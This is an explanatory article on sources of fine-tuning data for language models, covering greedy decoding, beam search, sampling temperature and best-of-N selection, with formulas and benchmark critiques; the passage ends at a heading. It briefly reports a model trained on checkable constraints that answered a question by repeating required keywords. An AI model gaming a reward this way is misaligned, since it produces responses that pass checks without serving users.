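# Choosing the response to train on: greedy decoding, best-of-N selection and tree search as sources of fine-tuning data

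## Supervised fine-tuning and where its responses come from

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of documents. After this training, it continues text well but doesn't reliably do what a user wants. Given an article and a request for a three-sentence summary, for example, it will probably continue the article. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a shorter round of training on prompts paired with responses, in which the model learns to reproduce each response token by token.

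Human annotators can write those responses, but they are slow and expensive, so developers commonly use a language model. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so developers must choose which answer to train on. The main options are the model's most likely output, the best of many sampled outputs, and an output built by step-by-step search.

### Reading a response off a language model

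Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to y_N, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Generating text requires a rule for picking a token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. It takes little computation, and Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, point out that it is deterministic, so the same model and prompt give the same response every time. However, it can miss the most probable response overall. Suppose a letter can open with "The" (probability 0.6) or "Dear" (0.4), and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "Dear". Greedy decoding takes "The" and ends with a response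 of probability 0.30, although the best response starting with "Dear" has probability 0.36.

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If u_v is the raw score that the network gives token v, then

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/T)}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature T = 1, these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which amounts to greedy decoding. Many set-ups also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 (top-p sampling).

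This request is the example throughout: *Write a short note telling the neighbours that the lift is out of order. Use exactly three bullet points and no commas.* A few lines of code can check both constraints. Suppose 30% of the model's samples at some fixed temperature satisfy both. Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, and we can't infer from the 30% figure whether that response satisfies them.

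The 30% figure is invented but plausible. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, sampled responses from five models to prompts with up to five checkable constraints. The share of responses that met every constraint ranged from 6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 26% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### What the training does with a response

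Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPAR*, a study of training for instruction following, write the SFT loss for a single response as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

This is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens. (Xiao and Zhu use the sum, which gives long responses more weight.) The prompt provides context, but its tokens don't count toward the loss. A response token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 has a negative log-probability of about 0.1, while one at 0.05 has about 3. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, so it pushes hardest on the tokens with the lowest probability.

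The formula has no term for quality. If the chosen note about the lift contains a comma, training raises the probability of that comma in that place, just as it raises the probability of the word "lift". It also reinforces any false statement, padded introduction or closing offer of further help in the response. Any judgement of quality has to be made earlier, when someone picks the response.

How closely a model copies the flaws in its training data is an empirical question. Xiao and Zhu discuss this concern for a strong model that learns from a weak model's answers. They cite experiments by Burns and colleagues in which GPT-4-level models were trained on GPT-2-level supervision. On 22 language classification tasks, the strong model recovered around 80% of the gap between the weak model's score and the score it would reach if trained on correct answers, so it was clearly doing more than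 copying mistakes. For example, if those two scores were 60 and 80, the strong model would score 76. But a classification label leaves little room for style, and it is not obvious that the result carries over to writing habits, which a long response reinforces at every token.

### Four decisions

A procedure for producing SFT data comes down to four decisions.

1. Which model writes the responses? This model is the generator. The model that trains on the chosen responses is the student.
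2. How does the generator produce candidates? It can write one greedy response, draw several independent samples, or work by tree search, which compares partial responses or revisions along the way.
3. What scores the candidates? The scorer can be a program, a reward model (a network trained to predict how good people would find a response) or a language model acting as judge. For the lift note, a program can count bullet points and commas. It cannot tell whether the note mentions the lift.
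4. Which candidates go into the training data? The options include the single best one, every one that passes, or a good one together with a bad one. There is also the awkward matter of prompts for which no candidate passes.

With one random sample per prompt and no scorer, about 70% of the training responses to requests like the lift note would break a constraint. Drawing more samples and keeping one that passes greatly reduces that share, but most of the generated text is discarded.

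Pyatkin and colleagues report all four decisions. They sampled completions from five generators, scored them with small checking programs, and kept two for each prompt, one that met every constraint and one that missed at least one. This gave 31,751 prompts with a pair each. Most of the models got the same easy prompts right and the same hard prompts wrong, a difficulty that any such filter faces. Of the fully correct cases, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five, so filtering for correctness partly meant filtering for easy prompts.

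The first decision determines whether the student learns from a stronger model or from itself. A stronger model's responses can contain things the student would almost never have written, and even an unselected response may be a large improvement. In self-training, the student generates the candidates, so each is something it could already produce, and only the selection adds new information. Before training, 30% of the student's lift notes were fine, and the hope is to increase that share.

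Published work often combines responses from a stronger model with responses the model generates itself. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned their smaller models on a strong model's responses to about 8,000 prompts, then ran three rounds of self-training with 10,000 prompts each. They skipped the first stage for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They had also trained the part of their system that judges and revises responses on a strong model's judgements and corrections. Measuring what self-training contributed therefore requires a comparison with the model after the first stage, and even then some of the improvement comes from the outside model used to train the judge.

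Several of the experiments that bear on the choice of responses do not use SFT at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs of a better response y_w and a worse response y_l to the same prompt. Its loss,

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

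where σ is the logistic function and β a constant, falls as the student P_θ makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, both measured against a frozen reference model P_ref, usually the student before training.

DPO can therefore use the lift notes that contain commas, which SFT would discard. This difference also means that a gain from selected data with DPO over unselected data with SFT may be due as much to the loss function as to the selection. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs, with reinforcement learning, in which the student generates new responses during training and the checkers reward the good ones. With the same starting SFT model and the same prompts, reinforcement learning reached 85.8% on IFEval, the first of the tests below, and DPO reached 76.9%.

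### The tests that recur

IFEval is the test closest to the lift note. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. The constraints come from 25 types that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, an exact number of bullet points or no commas. Scoring is inexpensive and reproducible, and it doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

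An "IFEval score" can still mean four things, because accuracy is measured by prompt or by instruction, and under a strict or a loose rule. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt only if the response meets all its constraints, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. If a prompt asks for a lift note with three bullets and no commas, a note with three bullets and one comma scores zero on the first measure and half on the second. Strict accuracy checks the response as written. Loose accuracy also accepts a response that passes after the program removes the first line, the last line, asterisks used for emphasis, or some combination of these. A reply whose only comma is in its opening line, "Sure, here it is:", therefore fails a ban on commas under the strict rule and passes under the loose one. That seems fair, but removing lines can also bring an overlong response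 within its word limit. For GPT-4 in November 2023, the four scores ranged from 76.9% to 85.4%, a spread as wide as many of the improvements reported in papers.

IFEval's age is a bigger problem. Pyatkin and colleagues noted in 2025 that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. They also built IFBench, which has the same format but 58 new constraint types, and leading models of the time scored below 50% on it. They concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. Selecting training data with IFEval's own checkers is therefore likely to produce a high IFEval score, which would be weak evidence that the model follows instructions in general.

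IFEval also doesn't check whether the response does the job. For example, three bullet points that each read "Lift" would pass a check for three bullet points. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) makes this its first objection to such tests, and its alternative adds requirements on content, which a language model judges. But the judge makes errors. Its F1 score against human annotators, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

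*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers constraints that code cannot check. Its 820 instructions have constraints on content, situation, style, format or the pattern of given examples, plus a mixed group. Most start from a plain request and add one constraint per level, up to five. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films from before 1990. This shows roughly where a model begins to fail, which can't be seen from a single average. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint, and the soft rate is the share of individual constraints met. Programs grade the closed tasks and a language model grades the open ones, so a score depends partly on the grader. *FollowBench* used a GPT-4 preview model, whereas *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*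 (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures general preference. The student and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions, and a judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the student's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing the length of answers can easily change the win rate. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

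Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. This narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

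This makes the length-controlled win rate a much better figure to quote, especially for selected data, since a scorer that favors long responses will produce a student that writes them. Length can still affect this figure, however. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length. A high correlation across dozens of very different models also does not guarantee that a two-point difference between two versions of the same student is meaningful.

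MT-Bench, an older and smaller test, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and a language model grades the answers. It is mainly useful for its second turn, because the other three tests mostly measure single replies. GPT-4's judgments agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

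The same study found weaknesses in such judges. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when shown two similar answers in both orders. It accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. Current judges are stronger, but many of the published MT-Bench scores come from judges of that generation. MT-Bench also has ten questions per category, so a small gain in any one category is close to noise.

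A model's score on one of these tests can rise while its score on another falls. When Pyatkin and colleagues used checkable constraints as the reward for an 8-billion-parameter model, IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2 while AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one of their examples, an over-trained model answered a question about flower prices by repeating the required keywords. Adding a reward model's score to the checks brought AlpacaEval 2 back to 31.6, with IFEval at 86.1. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on selected subsets of SFT data improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data set still gave a higher IFEval score.

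## Training on one response per prompt: greedy decoding, beam search or a single sample

The way to produce SFT data that takes the least computation is to generate one response per prompt and train on it without scoring it. For 10,000 prompts, this takes 10,000 generations, while choosing the best of eight samples takes 80,000, plus the computation for scoring them. A selection method therefore has to improve on the single response by enough to justify the extra computation. The single response can come from greedy decoding, beam search or one random draw, and the choice affects what the student learns.

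### Beam search and the most probable response

In the letter example above, greedy decoding misses the most probable response because it commits to "The" at the first step. Beam search can avoid this by keeping the K most probable partial responses instead of one. At each step, it extends them by every possible next token and again keeps the K most probable. With K = 2, it keeps both "The" and "Dear" after the first step. After the second, the "The" letter has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the "Dear" letter has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the search returns the "Dear" letter. A beam of two would still miss the most probable response if its first token ranked third. Beam search is also slower than greedy decoding. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) timed a translation model at 425.5 words per second with greedy decoding and 101.9 with a beam of five.

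A more probable response is often not a better one, partly because short responses tend to have higher probabilities. Each token multiplies the response's probability by a number below 1. A ten-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 0.001, while a hundred-token response at 0.9 per token has a total of only about 0.00003, even though each of its tokens is more probable.

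The most probable response may also be one of very many with nearly the same probability. In Kim and Rush's English-German translation model, the greedy output had 1.3% of the total probability on average, even though each output was a single sentence.

Repetition is a third problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that decoding for high probability can produce degenerate text. It also says that providers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1, partly to avoid loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) explains that loops arise when the model restarts from nearly the same position after a dead end and greedy decoding picks the same path as before. In one experiment, greedy decoding produced an average looping count of 11.84 and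 an accuracy of 44.43%.

Even so, the greedy response is often better than a typical sample. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling for seven models. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, greedy decoding scored higher for all seven. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, solved 58.5% of the problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. On AlpacaEval 2, sampling scored higher for six of the seven, mostly by about a point or less. These scores measure the quality of the responses, and a student trained on them may not show the same pattern.

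### What the student learns from each source

The SFT loss shows what each kind of data teaches. Suppose a generator with distribution P_G writes M samples at temperature 1 for the same prompt x. The student's average loss is

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P_\theta(y^{(m)}\mid x)\;\longrightarrow\;-\sum_{y}P_G(y\mid x)\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\;=\;H(P_G)+D_{\text{KL}}(P_G\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

as M grows. The entropy H(P_G) does not depend on the student. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the student's distribution equals the generator's. With enough samples, the loss therefore pulls the student toward the generator's whole distribution, including its mistakes, in proportion to how often it makes them. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, prove the matching statement about training steps: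 the gradient from responses sampled at temperature 1 equals, on average, the gradient of the full divergence.

(This holds for the summed loss. If the loss divides each response's total by its length, as in the first formula for SFT above, the target shifts toward short responses.)

With greedy decoding, all M responses are the same text, y*. The loss is then −log P_θ(y* | x), which reaches its minimum when the student gives y* a probability of 1. The student gets no information about other possible responses.

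Suppose the generator starts bullet points with a dash 60% of the time, a dot 30% and an asterisk 10%. Across thousands of similar prompts, single samples at temperature 1 contain the three marks in about those proportions, so one sample per prompt is enough to reproduce the distribution. Greedy responses contain only dashes, and lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0 raises the share of dashes from about 60% towards 100%.

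Greedy decoding thus works like a majority vote at each token. If the generator puts a comma after "Dear neighbours" 60% of the time, despite the ban on commas, greedy decoding puts one there every time, whereas at 40% it never does. The training data therefore leaves out errors the generator makes in a minority of samples but consistently includes those it makes in a majority.

The temperature used to sample the training data multiplies with the temperature at which the student later runs. A student that perfectly matches data sampled at T_train has learned the generator's scores divided by T_train. Running it at T_eval divides them again, so the student behaves like the generator at temperature T_train × T_eval. If both temperatures are 0.6, the effective temperature is 0.36, which is close enough to greedy decoding that repetitive loops become a concern.

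Temperature never changes which token ranks first, so a student model that learned its training distribution perfectly would give the same answers under greedy decoding whatever the temperature of its training data. If students trained on data sampled at different temperatures give different greedy answers, the difference comes from imperfect learning.

The arguments for each source depend on the student learning imperfectly. A small student can't match everything a large generator does, and Kim and Rush suggested that training on the most likely output keeps it from "wasting" capacity on the rest. The argument for sampling is that varied responses carry more of the generator's knowledge. But a sample also contains tokens to which the generator assigns low probability, and SFT makes each of them more probable in the student. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Aligned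 Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* that if the student already gives such a token a higher probability than the generator does, training on it moves the student further from the generator.

### Sequence-level distillation

Training a small model on a large model's complete outputs goes back to Kim and Rush, who called it sequence-level knowledge distillation. The sum in the formula above runs over every possible translation and is far too large to compute, so they replaced the generator's distribution with its single most probable output, which they approximated with beam search. They trained a large translation model, used it to translate the training sentences with a beam of five, and trained a small model on the results.

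The large English-German model had 221 million parameters and the small one had 84 million. When the small model was trained on human translations and used greedy decoding, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 14.7. Training it on the large model's translations instead raised this to 18.9. When the small model used beam search, the same change in training data raised its score from 17.6 to 19.0, close to the large model's 19.5.

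The small model also put far more of its probability on its greedy output (16.9%, up from 0.9%), which explains why it no longer needed beam search. Its perplexity on the test set rose from 8.2 to 22.7, so it gave the human translations much lower probability even as its own translations improved. This is the loss of spread derived above, and it did not lower the score here.

Kim and Rush mention random sampling as an alternative but report only that the approximate best output worked well, so their results do not show that it works better than a random sample. They also tried a simple form of selection, choosing the candidate closest to the human translation from a beam of 35. A second round of training on these choices raised the beam-search score from 19.0 to 19.3.

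The method became common in translation, where the source sentence determines most of the content. *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022) describes the resulting data as less complex and more deterministic than the original. This especially helps models that predict all the words of a translation at once, which might otherwise combine parts of two valid translations. A request for advice or a short story has many more good answers, so the benefit may not extend to these tasks. Javaheri and colleagues note that beam search is rarely used with modern language models, and Yan and colleagues note that much recent work on distilling long reasoning uses random samples as training data.

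### Tests of the generator's temperature

Developers often set the temperature without testing it. In *Montessori-Instruct*, for example, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) sampled instructions at temperature 1 for variety and responses at 0.6 "to reduce uncertainty". Few experiments have measured how the temperature affects instruction tuning, and the most direct one is two years old.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. Gemma-2-9b-it generated the responses, either with greedy decoding or as one sample at temperature 0.8. They then used SFT to train two students, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on each set of responses. GPT judges compared the students' answers with a baseline's on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. For both students, greedy data gave slightly higher length-controlled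 win rates on AlpacaEval 2, while sampled data gave slightly higher win rates on Arena-Hard. Averaged over the two tests, sampling was ahead by about 0.2 points, which is too small a gap to justify preferring either setting. They do conclude, from a wider temperature sweep with one student, that higher temperatures help. Both students answered with greedy decoding, where the argument above predicts little difference.

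Yan and colleagues ran experiments on mathematics with stronger models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student by SFT on solutions sampled at temperature 0.6 or 1.0, and tested it on AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. The table compares their results with those of Xu and colleagues.

| Source | Generator | Student | Test | Cooler data | Warmer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
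| Xu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9b-it | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | AlpacaEval 2 | 16.1 (T = 0) | 15.7 (T = 0.8) |
| | | | Arena-Hard | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| | | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| | | | Arena-Hard | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Yan and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 81.7 (T = 0.6) | 83.1 (T = 1.0) |
| | | | AIME 2025 | 71.9 | 76.1 |
| | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
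| | | | AIME 2025 | 71.3 | 70.2 |

Training on the data sampled at a higher temperature gave the higher AIME score in three of the four comparisons, but most of these gaps are about one problem or less, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. The student's training loss stayed higher on the higher-temperature data, so a low training loss is a poor guide to which data is better. The loss partly reflects how predictable the responses are.

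Using both temperatures gave the best results. Training on 50,000 solutions sampled at temperature 0.6 and then 50,000 at 1.0 gave 85.2 and 81.3 on the two years' problems. Training on 100,000 solutions all sampled at 1.0 gave 83.1 and 78.9.

The best temperature also depends on the generator. In *In Good GRACEs*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on school mathematics problems, with 16 unfiltered solutions per problem. The student's accuracy rose with temperature and then fell, peaking at 0.8 when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions and at 0.4 when a 1.5-billion-parameter one did. This is plausibly because a weaker generator makes more mistakes as its output becomes more random, so the mistakes outweigh the benefit of variety at a lower temperature. The score they propose,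 which they compute from the student's gradients on about 2,000 responses before any training, predicted 0.9 and 0.5. Those predictions are close enough to narrow the search for a temperature, at least in mathematics.

The most recent comparison with fully greedy data is in the appendix to Javaheri and colleagues' paper of September 2026. The main generator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The students trained by SFT for one pass over one solution per question. They again answered with greedy decoding. Solutions sampled at temperature 1 were marginally better training data than greedy ones, but the paper gives no figures for the difference.

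The same appendix tests whether checking the solutions helps. The generator had 8, 32 or 64 attempts at each question, and the training data included one correct solution per question and left out questions that had none. With eight attempts, checking raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 35.8% to 36.6% for the 0.5-billion-parameter student and from 80.1% to 80.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's reported accuracy falls from 61.1% without the check to 42.9% with it, which contradicts the paper's summary of a gain of roughly one point and may be an error.

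Allowing 32 or 64 attempts per question gave slightly worse results than allowing 8. The paper doesn't explain why, but the extra attempts mainly add questions that the generator failed on its first eight tries. A correct answer to one of these questions is more likely to come from flawed reasoning or luck.

All these effects are small compared with the effect of changing the generator. When Qwen3-14B wrote the solutions instead, the 7-billion-parameter student's average fell from 80.1% to 54.4%. But the tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered the score of a student that had learned to write long solutions.

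For self-training, the derivation implies that a student has nothing to learn, on average, from its own unfiltered samples at temperature 1, because it already matches the distribution they came from. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, nevertheless obtained large gains from one sample per prompt without checking whether any of the programs worked. Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own answers to about 10,000 programming problems raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models they tried improved.

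The gain came from changing the sampling settings. The best run in their sweep sampled only from the ten most probable tokens, at a temperature of 2.0. Their explanation is that in some places in code only one token is right, while in others several approaches would work. Cutting off the unlikely tokens removes errors in the first case, and the high temperature preserves variety in the second. Without training, changing the original model's temperature moved its score only between 41.3% and 43.5%. When they sampled without a cut-off, the score depended mainly on the product T_train × T_eval and peaked near 1.2. It is unknown whether any of this holds for instruction following. A rule such as "no commas" applies to the whole response, and a comma is often among the ten most probable tokens, so the cut-off would often fail to exclude it.

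### When one response is enough

One response per prompt is a reasonable choice when the generator is clearly stronger than the student and most of its responses are acceptable. Scoring a hundred responses, by program or by hand, is an easy way to check whether most are acceptable. The 30% pass rate assumed for the lift note is far too low to justify training on one response per prompt.

For a strong generator, the evidence slightly favors a temperature between 0.6 and 1 over greedy decoding. A weak generator probably needs a lower temperature on tasks with one right answer. For instruction following, the measured difference is so small that the choice can depend on other considerations, such as how easy greedy decoding is to reproduce.

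Repeated sentences, and responses that run until they hit the length limit, are signs that greedy or low-temperature decoding is failing. SFT on these responses would teach the student to repeat itself too. A higher temperature makes loops less common, but *Wait, Wait, Wait...* found that it does not correct the learning errors behind them, so filtering out the remaining cases is still worthwhile. Yan and colleagues removed truncated and repetitive responses even though they sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and above.

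The other symptom is an error that recurs on every run. If the greedy lift note contains a comma, running the generator again produces the same comma, and notes for similar prompts will probably have one in the same place. Drawing ten or twenty samples for a few failing prompts shows what to do about it. If some samples pass, the generator can do the task, and selecting among several candidates should improve the data. If none pass, more samples of the same kind are unlikely to help much, and the money is better spent on a clearer prompt or a different generator.

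## Best-of-N selection: the procedure and its arithmetic

When a generator produces good responses only some of the time, drawing several per prompt and scoring them gives better training data than keeping the first one. The procedure is short:

1. Draw N responses to each prompt independently from the generator, at a temperature above zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as the typical range for N.
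2. Score every response.
3. Keep the response with the highest score, or keep every response that passes a check.
4. Fine-tune the student on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss.
5. Optionally, make the fine-tuned student the new generator and start again.

### Keeping the best and keeping what passes

Authors call both versions of step 3 "rejection sampling", but the two produce different data. Keeping the highest-scored response gives exactly one response per prompt, even when all N candidates are bad. If all eight lift notes contain commas, one of them still goes into the training data.

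Keeping every response that passes leaves out prompts where no sample passes, and it takes more responses from easy prompts than from hard ones. With eight samples, a prompt with a 30% pass rate contributes 2.4 responses on average, and one with a 90% pass rate contributes 7.2. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that this weights each prompt by its pass rate, so the student gets the most training on prompts the generator already answers well.

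Picking the highest score also gives the scorer more influence than a pass/fail check does. A pass/fail check only removes failures, so if two-thirds of the generator's correct lift notes open with a greeting, two-thirds of the kept notes will too. Picking the highest score also ranks the acceptable responses, so if a reward model scores long notes slightly higher, the kept notes will be longer than the generator's average.

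A third procedure is to draw responses one at a time and stop at the first that passes. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call this rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a fraction p of responses pass, it takes 1/p draws on average, or 3.3 for the lift note. With a limit of eight draws, the average is 3.1, and the chance of finding a passing note is the same as when drawing eight every time. Stopping early therefore saves about 60% of the generation if one passing response per prompt is enough. But drawing all eight at once usually takes less time and provides spare responses to choose from.

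### The chance of finding a good response

Suppose each response passes with probability p. All N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For the lift note, with p = 0.3 and N = 8, the chance that at least one response passes is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Researchers who test models on code or mathematics call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of samples. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) notes that it equals the expected score of the best response when a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

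The number of samples needed grows quickly as the task gets harder. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one pass takes 9 samples at p = 0.3, 59 at p = 0.05 and 299 at p = 0.01.

The formula gives too high a result when applied to an average pass rate, because prompts differ in difficulty. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 60% and the other half have 0%, the average is still 30%, but eight samples yield a passing response for only half the prompts. The curve flattens as p rises, so a spread of pass rates always gives a lower result than a single rate with the same average.

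This effect is large in practice. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the products of 40,000 chemical reactions, with eight samples per reaction. Across all reactions, 16.6% of the samples were correct. If every reaction had had that pass rate, 77% would have had at least one correct sample, but only 51.8% did. A pilot run on a few hundred prompts therefore gives a much better forecast than the formula, provided it records the result for each prompt separately.

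### Selecting on a continuous score

A reward model gives each response a number, and ties are rare. The chance that the winner outscores one fresh sample from the same generator is then easy to find. Draw N + 1 responses and set one aside at random as the fresh sample. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh one has it with probability 1/(N + 1). The best of the other N therefore wins with probability

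$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The formula gives a win rate of 80% for N = 4 and 98.5% for N = 64. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is in general an upper limit, because ties lower the win rate. With a pass/fail check on the lift note and a tie counted as half a win, the win rate for N = 8 is 82%, compared with 89% from the formula.

These percentages describe the scorer's ranking, and a person or another judge may disagree with it. They also use a random sample as the baseline, which is often worse than the greedy response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the practical improvement in win rate over greedy decoding at 10–20% for N = 64, far less than one might expect from the formula.

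### How far selection moves the distribution

Selection makes some responses more common than in the generator's output and others less common. The size of this change matters because a student that stays close to the original model is more likely to keep its other abilities.

With P_G(y | x) again the generator's probability for response y, let F(y) be the fraction of the generator's responses that score below y. Response y is selected if it is one of the N draws and the other N − 1 all score lower. Its probability after selection is therefore

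$$P_N(y\mid x)=N\,P_G(y\mid x)\,F(y)^{N-1}$$

With N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile of the scores becomes 3.8 times as likely as before, and one at the median becomes a sixteenth as likely. Responses below roughly the 74th percentile become less likely. No response becomes more than N times as likely, so a kind of note that the generator writes once in 10,000 attempts makes up at most 0.64% of the data selected with N = 64, however high it scores.

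The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence summarises the change in one number. It is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Taking the logarithm of the ratio P_N/P_G gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_N\,\|\,P_G)=\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y)\big]$$

where the average runs over selected responses. For a single random draw, F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner has the largest F of the N draws, and the largest of N uniform numbers has density N u^(N−1). Hence

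$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y)\big]=\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u\;du=-\frac{1}{N},\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P_N\,\|\,P_G)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers quote it as exact. The bound is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same response twice in N draws, as with most long responses. It is loose for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few short answers have most of the probability.

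The formula also fails for pass/fail checks. Once one candidate passes, further samples change nothing, so the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p). For the lift note this limit is 1.20 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 for N = 64.

The table gives these quantities for several values of N. The fourth column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| N | At least one lift note passes (p = 0.3) | Winner outscores a fresh sample | Winner's average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
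|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 51% | 67% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 76% | 80% | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 94% | 89% | 1.4 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 94% | 1.8 | 1.84 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 98.5% | 2.3 | 3.17 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 1 sample to 4 adds 30 points to the win rate for three extra generations per prompt, while going from 16 to 64 adds about 4 points for 48 extra. The divergence keeps growing, by almost 0.7 nats per doubling at large N. A large N therefore moves the data further from the generator for little measured benefit, and it gives the scorer's mistakes more influence over what gets selected.

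Still, in the worked examples that Beirami and colleagues give, the win rate of best-of-N is close to the highest that any method could reach at the same divergence. Stopping at the first response above a threshold does slightly worse. If a fraction w of responses clear the threshold, the win rate is 1 − w/2 and the divergence is log(1/w). Matching the 94% win rate of best-of-16 requires w = 2/17, which gives a divergence of 2.14 nats instead of 1.84. But it takes only 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, so the threshold is the better choice when computation matters more than staying close to the generator. The threshold has to be set in advance, however, and a suitable score for one prompt may be far too low for another.

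### How much of this the student recovers

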